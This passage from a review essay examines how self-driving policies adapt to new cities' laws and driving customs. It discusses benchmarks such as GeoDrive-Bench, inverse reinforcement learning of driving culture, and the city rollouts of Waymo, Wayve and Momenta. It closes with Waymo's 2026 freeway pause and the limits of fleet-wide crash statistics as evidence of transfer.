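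Twenty-four people assessed eight cases, and 70.3% thought the instructions strictly followed the local law. LLaDA only slightly improved the paths of a planner trained on Singapore recordings and tested in Boston, reducing the L2 error from 0.63 m to 0.62 m and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Few three-second plans depend on a rule that differs between the two cities, so an average over all of them is a poor test of the method. LLaDA was too slow to run while a car was driving.

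A keyword search of a driver's handbook can't find unwritten habits. In the "Pittsburgh left", for example, a driver who is turning left goes as soon as the light turns green, before the oncoming traffic. No handbook recommends this, or lists the gap that local drivers accept when they merge. A honk may indicate that the car has broken a custom, but only afterwards, and it doesn't identify the custom.

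### Rules as text, logic or training

A later benchmark, *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026), tests more directly whether a model can apply local rules. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes from China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and the United States. The questions never name the country, so a model must infer it from signs, number plates and road markings.

The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 57.9% of questions correctly, and 70.3% when the prompt included the relevant rule. On questions about what a scene contains, it scored 97.0% for the United States but only 16.4% for Japan, where stop signs are inverted triangles. Adding the rule raised its score for Japan to 82.4%. However, a rule can reveal much of the answer. Another model scored 64.6% with the rule and no picture, higher than its 58.8% with the picture and no rule.

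Ma and colleagues also trained the model to answer without being given the rule, by having it match the answers of a copy that received the rule. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score to 75.7% and its score on Japanese scenes to 97.2%. But on questions that require identifying the country and recalling one of its rules, the Japanese score rose only from 26.7% to 28.1%. The model may have learned to recognise a Japanese stop sign without learning much else about driving in Japan. The benchmark involves no driving, so a model that answers correctly may still plan the wrong path.

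Keeping the rules outside the model makes them easier to inspect and replace. *DriveMCP* (2026), a driver-assistance system, stores each jurisdiction's traffic code, signs, speed units and driving side in a separate package, so engineers can add a country without retraining the whole system. Rules written in formal logic would be stricter, because a program could check every plan against them. But according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a method using GPT-4 translated traffic rules into logic with 72.91% accuracy, so a person would have to correct more than a quarter of the translations.

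### Local preferences in twelve numbers

Inverse reinforcement learning can capture habits that no code contains. It works backwards from recorded behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Lu and colleagues split the reward into a part that all drivers share and a part that depends on local culture:

$$R(s,a) = \Phi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad Q(s,a) = \Psi(s,a)^\top w.$$

$\Phi$ describes an action in a given state with twelve numbers, and $w$ contains twelve weights that represent the local culture. $\Psi$ is the discounted sum of $\Phi$ over the rest of the drive, so $Q$ is the driver's expected return from the action.

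Suppose that only two of the numbers mattered, progress and closeness to other cars. Merging now has $\Psi = (5, -3)$ and waiting has $\Psi = (2, -1)$. With weights of 1 and 1, merging is worth 2 and waiting 1, so the driver merges. In a place where closeness counts twice as much, merging is worth −1 and waiting 0, so the driver waits. (The real twelve numbers come out of a neural network and have no such labels.)

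Lu and colleagues trained $\Psi$ on all their German motorway data, with every weight in $w$ set to 1. They then kept $\Psi$ fixed and fitted $w$, using 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data. If these shares refer to distance, they come to roughly 90 km and 110 km of recorded driving. Training compares the model's accelerations with the recorded ones, so the method is closer to imitation learning than its name suggests.

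These are the errors compared with local drivers, with the German model used directly and after fitting $w$:

| Measure | China, direct | China, fitted | USA, direct | USA, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.13 m/s | 0.004 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0.7 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² | 0.46 m/s² |
| Time to collision | 5.5 s | 1.8 s | 5.3 s | 0.42 s |

Fitting $w$ reduced the error in five of the six comparisons but raised it for American acceleration, from 0.4 to 0.46 m/s². Acceleration is the model's only output, so the model controls it most directly.

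The Chinese speed error of 0.004 m/s is also hard to interpret. It can't be an ordinary average error over the same drivers, because after fitting, the average speeds of the conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers still differed from the recordings by 0.1 to 0.3 m/s. The German traffic was probably much lighter, so the twelve weights may partly reflect congestion rather than driving culture.

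### Borders and places without data

AnyD has no row of numbers for a city outside its training data. Zhu and colleagues added Guangzhou by fine-tuning the model on a mix of local recordings and the old ones. The error in Guangzhou was 0.84 m, and the average error in the old cities barely changed. Until a new city has recordings, engineers could use the row from a similar city, but similar cities can have different traffic laws. For example, right turns on red are generally illegal in New York City but generally legal just outside it.

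DLE can fall back on its base policy where the map has no memory, which is safe only if that policy is cautious enough for the local traffic. Unlike DLE, a system like LLaDA can apply a published traffic code on the first day, but it has no information about local driving habits.

At a border, legal rules change at an exact line, while following distances probably change gradually. DLE's network combines information from neighbouring points on the map, which suits gradual changes but could blur legal ones. A wrong location is also risky for language models. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy dropped noticeably when they replaced the correct rule with a mismatched one, because the models didn't check the rule against the scene. None of these studies tested driving across a border.

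### Whether to copy unsafe or illegal habits

Lu and colleagues define driving culture as a shared pattern of behaviour that goes beyond traffic regulations and sometimes contradicts them. They argue that cars that ignore it lose public trust. Li and colleagues add that a car that doesn't adapt to local norms behaves unpredictably and can cause unsafe situations. The measurements from Chinese motorways suggest that a car that waits for a textbook gap may also never merge.

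A policy that copies local drivers may learn unsafe habits, because a habit can be common in recordings without being safe. Lu and colleagues count any departure from local times to collision as an error, so a car that kept a safer distance than local drivers would score worse. A fleet would also repeat a bad habit in every car, whereas human drivers differ. A custom that works between drivers who know it may still endanger pedestrians unfamiliar with it.

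A car can expect a local habit without adopting it, which avoids much of the dispute. In Pittsburgh, for example, it can let an oncoming driver turn first without ever turning first itself. In Deng and colleagues' street test, DLE changed lanes early where illegally parked vehicles often blocked the road.

Imitation learning doesn't automatically distinguish traffic rules from local driving style, so the choice of recordings matters. AnyD imitates the drivers of the cars that collected its data, who were presumably careful employees, while Lu and colleagues' method imitates ordinary motorists. Engineers could also use local style only to choose among lawful actions, and Zhu and colleagues suggest adding explicit traffic rules to AnyD in future work.

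The hardest cases are those where obeying the law may add risk, such as keeping to the speed limit when everyone else is driving much faster. Researchers could use a simulator to compare a law-abiding car with one that follows local custom among the same drivers, but none of these studies did so.

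## How companies take self-driving vehicles into new cities

Robotaxi companies combine several of these methods when they enter a city. They record people driving there, train their software on local data and in simulation, and keep a person at the wheel until they trust the software. They describe these steps fairly openly but publish little about how well their cars drive in a city before any local training. Their published results also cover the whole system of sensors, maps, software and remote staff, so readers can't tell how well the driving policy performs on its own.

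### Waymo's steps into a city

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and described a single approach for every new city. Combined with the company's accounts of Tokyo, London and its latest American cities, it gives this sequence:

1. People drive the cars by hand to map the streets and record local driving.
2. Engineers build a simulation of the city, then train and test the system in it.
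3. The system drives on public roads with a trained specialist behind the wheel.
4. Waymo compares its performance with a "proven baseline", looks for local differences and retrains the system where necessary.
5. The cars drive with nobody behind the wheel, at first carrying only employees.
6. Members of the public ride within a limited area, starting with people on a waiting list. The area then grows.

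If the baseline is performance in cities that Waymo already serves, the comparison measures something close to the generalisation gap. The announcement includes no results from this comparison. Waymo claims that the local differences it has to train for are "becoming fewer with every city", but gives no count or example.

The dates of the steps are easier to check. These come from Waymo's own posts, except for the start of human driving in London:

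| Place | Earlier step | Later step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Human driving, April 2025 | Supervised autonomous driving, by March 2026 | Under 12 months |
| London | Human driving, December 2025 | Supervised autonomous driving, April 2026 | About 4 months |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | Driverless testing, from late November 2025 | First public riders, 24 February 2026 | About 3 months at most |
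| Denver, San Diego, Tampa | Driverless testing, after 8 July 2026 | First public riders, 2 September 2026 | Under 8 weeks |
| Nashville | First public riders, 7 April 2026 | Open to anyone, 25 June 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Dallas | First public riders, 24 February 2026 | Open to anyone, 4 August 2026 | 23 weeks |

Denver, San Diego and Tampa probably moved from driverless testing to public rides faster than earlier cities did. That fits Waymo's claim that it encounters less that is new in each city, but more experienced staff or a greater willingness to hurry would also shorten the process. The time riders spend on a waiting list is even weaker evidence about driving, because it also depends on how many cars the company has.

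The process continues after a service opens to the public. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took San Diego's service north to La Jolla within two months of opening. Freeways are a separate stage, even in a city that Waymo already serves. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways.

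### Tokyo and London

Tokyo, where traffic keeps to the left, was Waymo's first city outside the United States. In April 2025, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu began driving Waymo's cars manually in seven wards. According to Waymo (2025), their driving would supply 3D maps for a simulation of the city, where engineers could adapt the system to local traffic patterns and road features. It would also give the developers examples of how professionals drive in Tokyo.

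Waymo (2026) reported that the human drives covered everything from wide main roads to narrow local streets, and that by March 2026 the system was driving with Nihon Kotsu staff behind the wheel. In September, Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* described the cars as "confidently" handling narrow streets and dense crowds, but gave no intervention or error rate to support this. Validation was still under way 17 months after the first drives, with drivers on board. Waymo plans to start driverless public rides in 2027 and gradually expand the fleet to around 100 cars, if it gets the permits.

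Waymo moved faster in London, where people began driving its cars in December 2025, according to Just Auto's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London*. In January 2026, about 24 cars were mapping the city and collecting data, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026). Waymo (2026) reported that by 14 April, local professionals had driven tens of thousands of miles, engineers had used the data to train the system in a simulated London, and supervised autonomous driving was starting.

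Driving in Tokyo may have prepared the system for London, because both cities have left-hand traffic and many narrow streets. But preparation in London could equally have been shorter because the regulations were different or because the company had already expanded abroad once. Neither city is a test of zero-shot transfer, or of training without local demonstrations as in NOMAD, because people drove the vehicles in both cities before autonomous driving began.

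In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman that some of what a car learns in one city doesn't carry over to another. For example, sirens sound slightly different in each city, and solid and flashing lights mean different things in different places. A change in the meaning of a light is a correct-action shift, and more practice in Phoenix would not reveal it. In unusual scenes, the car can ask a remote operator for help, for example to confirm that a person waving it through a red light is authorised to do so.

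Data collection can also put cars where a taxi service would seldom send them. Residents of Shoreditch, in east London, complained that Waymo cars kept reversing down a narrow street at night. Panigrahi said the cars were gathering data there, though few passengers would call a car to that street. He said Waymo now had enough data and was avoiding it. Some streets therefore appear more often in the recordings than they would in taxi trips, so performance during data collection and performance in later service are averaged over different mixes of situations.

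The limited evidence of driving problems in London fits the city's layout. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports evidence of hesitancy and unexpected manoeuvres that caused risk. *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) describes a test car that stopped in a single-lane one-way street, apparently because its software could not determine whether a car being parked was an obstacle. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic, and this is one incident. A narrow street makes the decision harder because the car can't go round, but cars also park in American cities, and nobody has published how often the same system gets stuck in each place.

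### Wayve in London and Momenta in Munich

In September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve opened autonomous rides in London to the public, using Ford Mustang Mach-Es with drivers still on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). Because the service operates in Wayve's home country, it provides little evidence of how well the company's driving policy works abroad. The drivers can also take over, which hides some mistakes that passengers would otherwise experience.

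On 18 November 2026, Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving systems, began offering free rides through Uber in northern Munich, with a safety officer in every car. According to Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026), a trade-press article with a promotional tone, the company had been preparing in Europe since 2021 by building up data reserves, data centres and local research teams. Those five years cover Europe as a whole, so they don't measure how long Munich took.

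Gasgoo describes Chinese road data as a foundation for training, but lists several things that the cars still have to learn in Germany:

- tram tracks and cycle lanes
- who has priority at junctions
- how pedestrians, cyclists and cars deal with one another

The list is plausible and includes both new road layouts and new driving habits. But the article gives no result for a car trained only in China, so it doesn't show which of these differences caused trouble or how much local data solved it.

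Momenta's test permit covers urban roads in all of Germany, so the company doesn't have to apply city by city. A permit can therefore transfer between cities more easily than a driving policy does. European privacy rules, however, restrict sending recordings of faces, number plates and locations outside Europe, so a company may need to store and process its local training data there.

### The withdrawal from freeways

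Waymo's biggest setback of 2026 happened on roads it already served. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered driverless freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back traffic in every lane.

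On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

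A move to a new city can't have been the cause, because Waymo had offered freeway rides in California since November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. But a closure alters the road layout for a few hours, and a traffic break suspends normal driving for a few minutes. Both change the correct action, even on a road that may be familiar. The regulator's statement describes what the cars did but not why, so they may have failed to detect the closure, or detected it and planned badly.

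Similar incidents had also happened on 18 May. Waymo then paused freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The department said that cars kept entering active construction zones despite those changes. The corrections evidently didn't cover enough kinds of closure. The public reports don't show how often the corrections worked, because they don't give the number of construction zones that Waymo's cars passed correctly.

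The nationwide pause also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the regulator's examples came from the Bay Area. This would be a sensible precaution if the same software drives in every city, because flaws would then transfer between cities, just as good driving may.

Failures elsewhere are harder to attribute. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars kept meeting unexpected situations as the company expanded to 15 cities. New streets and driving customs could explain this, but a larger fleet would also meet rare situations more often in its old cities. Only the rate of such situations per mile, measured separately for old and new cities, could distinguish the two explanations.

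### Why fleet-wide crash rates can't settle the question

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. This is strong evidence that the system has been safe where it has driven, but it doesn't show whether a policy trained in one city works in the next.

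New cities contribute so few miles to fleet-wide crash statistics that a poor safety record in one could easily go unnoticed. In Waymo's previous analysis, which ran to the end of March 2026, Atlanta contributed about 5.4 million of 220 million miles, or 2.5%. If the cars had crashed five times as often there as elsewhere, close to the human rate, the fleet-wide reduction in injury crashes would have been about 80% instead of 82%.

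Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. It opens a service only after its own tests, begins in a small area and adds streets later. If the system performs badly in a district, the company can delay opening there, so the problem leads to longer preparation instead of a crash. Comparing Waymo's cars with people who drive in the same area accounts for how dangerous the area is for people, but it can't include streets where Waymo hasn't yet let the car drive alone.

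Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Judging how well a policy transfers to a new city is even harder, because the software driving there in the sixth month may have been trained on data from the first five, and the maps improve too. A good cumulative record could come from a policy that transferred well at once or from one that started badly and adapted quickly.

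Crash statistics don't include failures in which the car hits nothing, such as when it blocks a street, asks for remote help or drives into a closed lane. Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, not freeways.

Atlanta is the most informative case because Waymo reports it separately. Waymo's cars there had 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Both results are statistically significant, and they are good evidence that Waymo's whole procedure, including the local preparation, worked on Atlanta's roads and in its traffic.

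There is no sign that Waymo's cars drove worse in Atlanta than in its other cities, but a moderate drop in performance would be hard to detect because the crash counts are small. Waymo's fleet-wide figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.9 for human drivers. If people in Atlanta crash at that average rate, an 86% reduction means Waymo's cars had about three injury crashes in 5.4 million miles there. At Waymo's fleet-wide rate they would have had about four, and at twice that rate about eight.

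For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, even the comparison between Waymo and human drivers in Atlanta is uncertain. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the distance Waymo drove there, and Waymo had none. A driver with the average human crash rate would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time.

Results from American cities are even weaker evidence for cities abroad. The London Assembly committee was unconvinced that they would apply to London's complex road network. The human drivers used for comparison also differ. If London's drivers have fewer serious crashes per mile than those in American cities, the same robotaxi crash rate would be a smaller improvement in London.

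### Figures that would show transfer

Testing whether a driving policy transfers to a new city requires separate figures for each city and month, starting with the first supervised drive. It also requires the software version and road type, because a change in either could be mistaken for adaptation.

| Figure | What it would show | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per mile by the person at the wheel | Performance before local training and how fast it improves | Absent from the company accounts of Tokyo, London and Munich |
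| Amount of local data used in training | How much adaptation the city needed | For London, only "tens of thousands of miles" of human driving |
| Driverless miles | How much driving the other figures cover | Waymo publishes them by city |
| Crashes by severity, with a human benchmark | Safety after launch | Waymo publishes them, with downloads by city |
| Remote-help requests, blocked roads and traffic violations | Failures without a crash | Absent from Waymo's crash comparison |

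Safety-driver interventions are the most useful measure of how a system adapts to a new city, because they happen often enough to measure and begin before the system has adapted. However, cautious safety drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, and a company may start on easy streets, where fewer interventions are needed. Driving the same routes with the original software and each later version would separate the effect of adaptation from that of a change of route.

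Waymo's public crash data come close to a monthly record. The release notes list files of driverless miles by location and of individual crashes, each with an identifier from the federal reporting system. Waymo (2025) also keeps earlier releases available for download. One benchmark file covers September 2020 to June 2025, so at least some of the totals appear to be cumulative. If so, subtracting each release's totals from those in the next could give a city's figures for roughly each quarter. Quarterly figures would be enough to track minor crashes in a large service, but a new city might go several quarters without a serious crash.

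Researchers would also have to compare crashes of similar severity. According to Waymo, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph in 43% of its reported collisions in San Francisco and 34% in Austin. A simple count of collisions would partly measure how often other vehicles bump into stationary robotaxis.

Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to monthly data published by the state's regulator and reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was Waymo's first month of public service in San Diego, but the statewide total combines rides there with those in San Francisco and Los Angeles.
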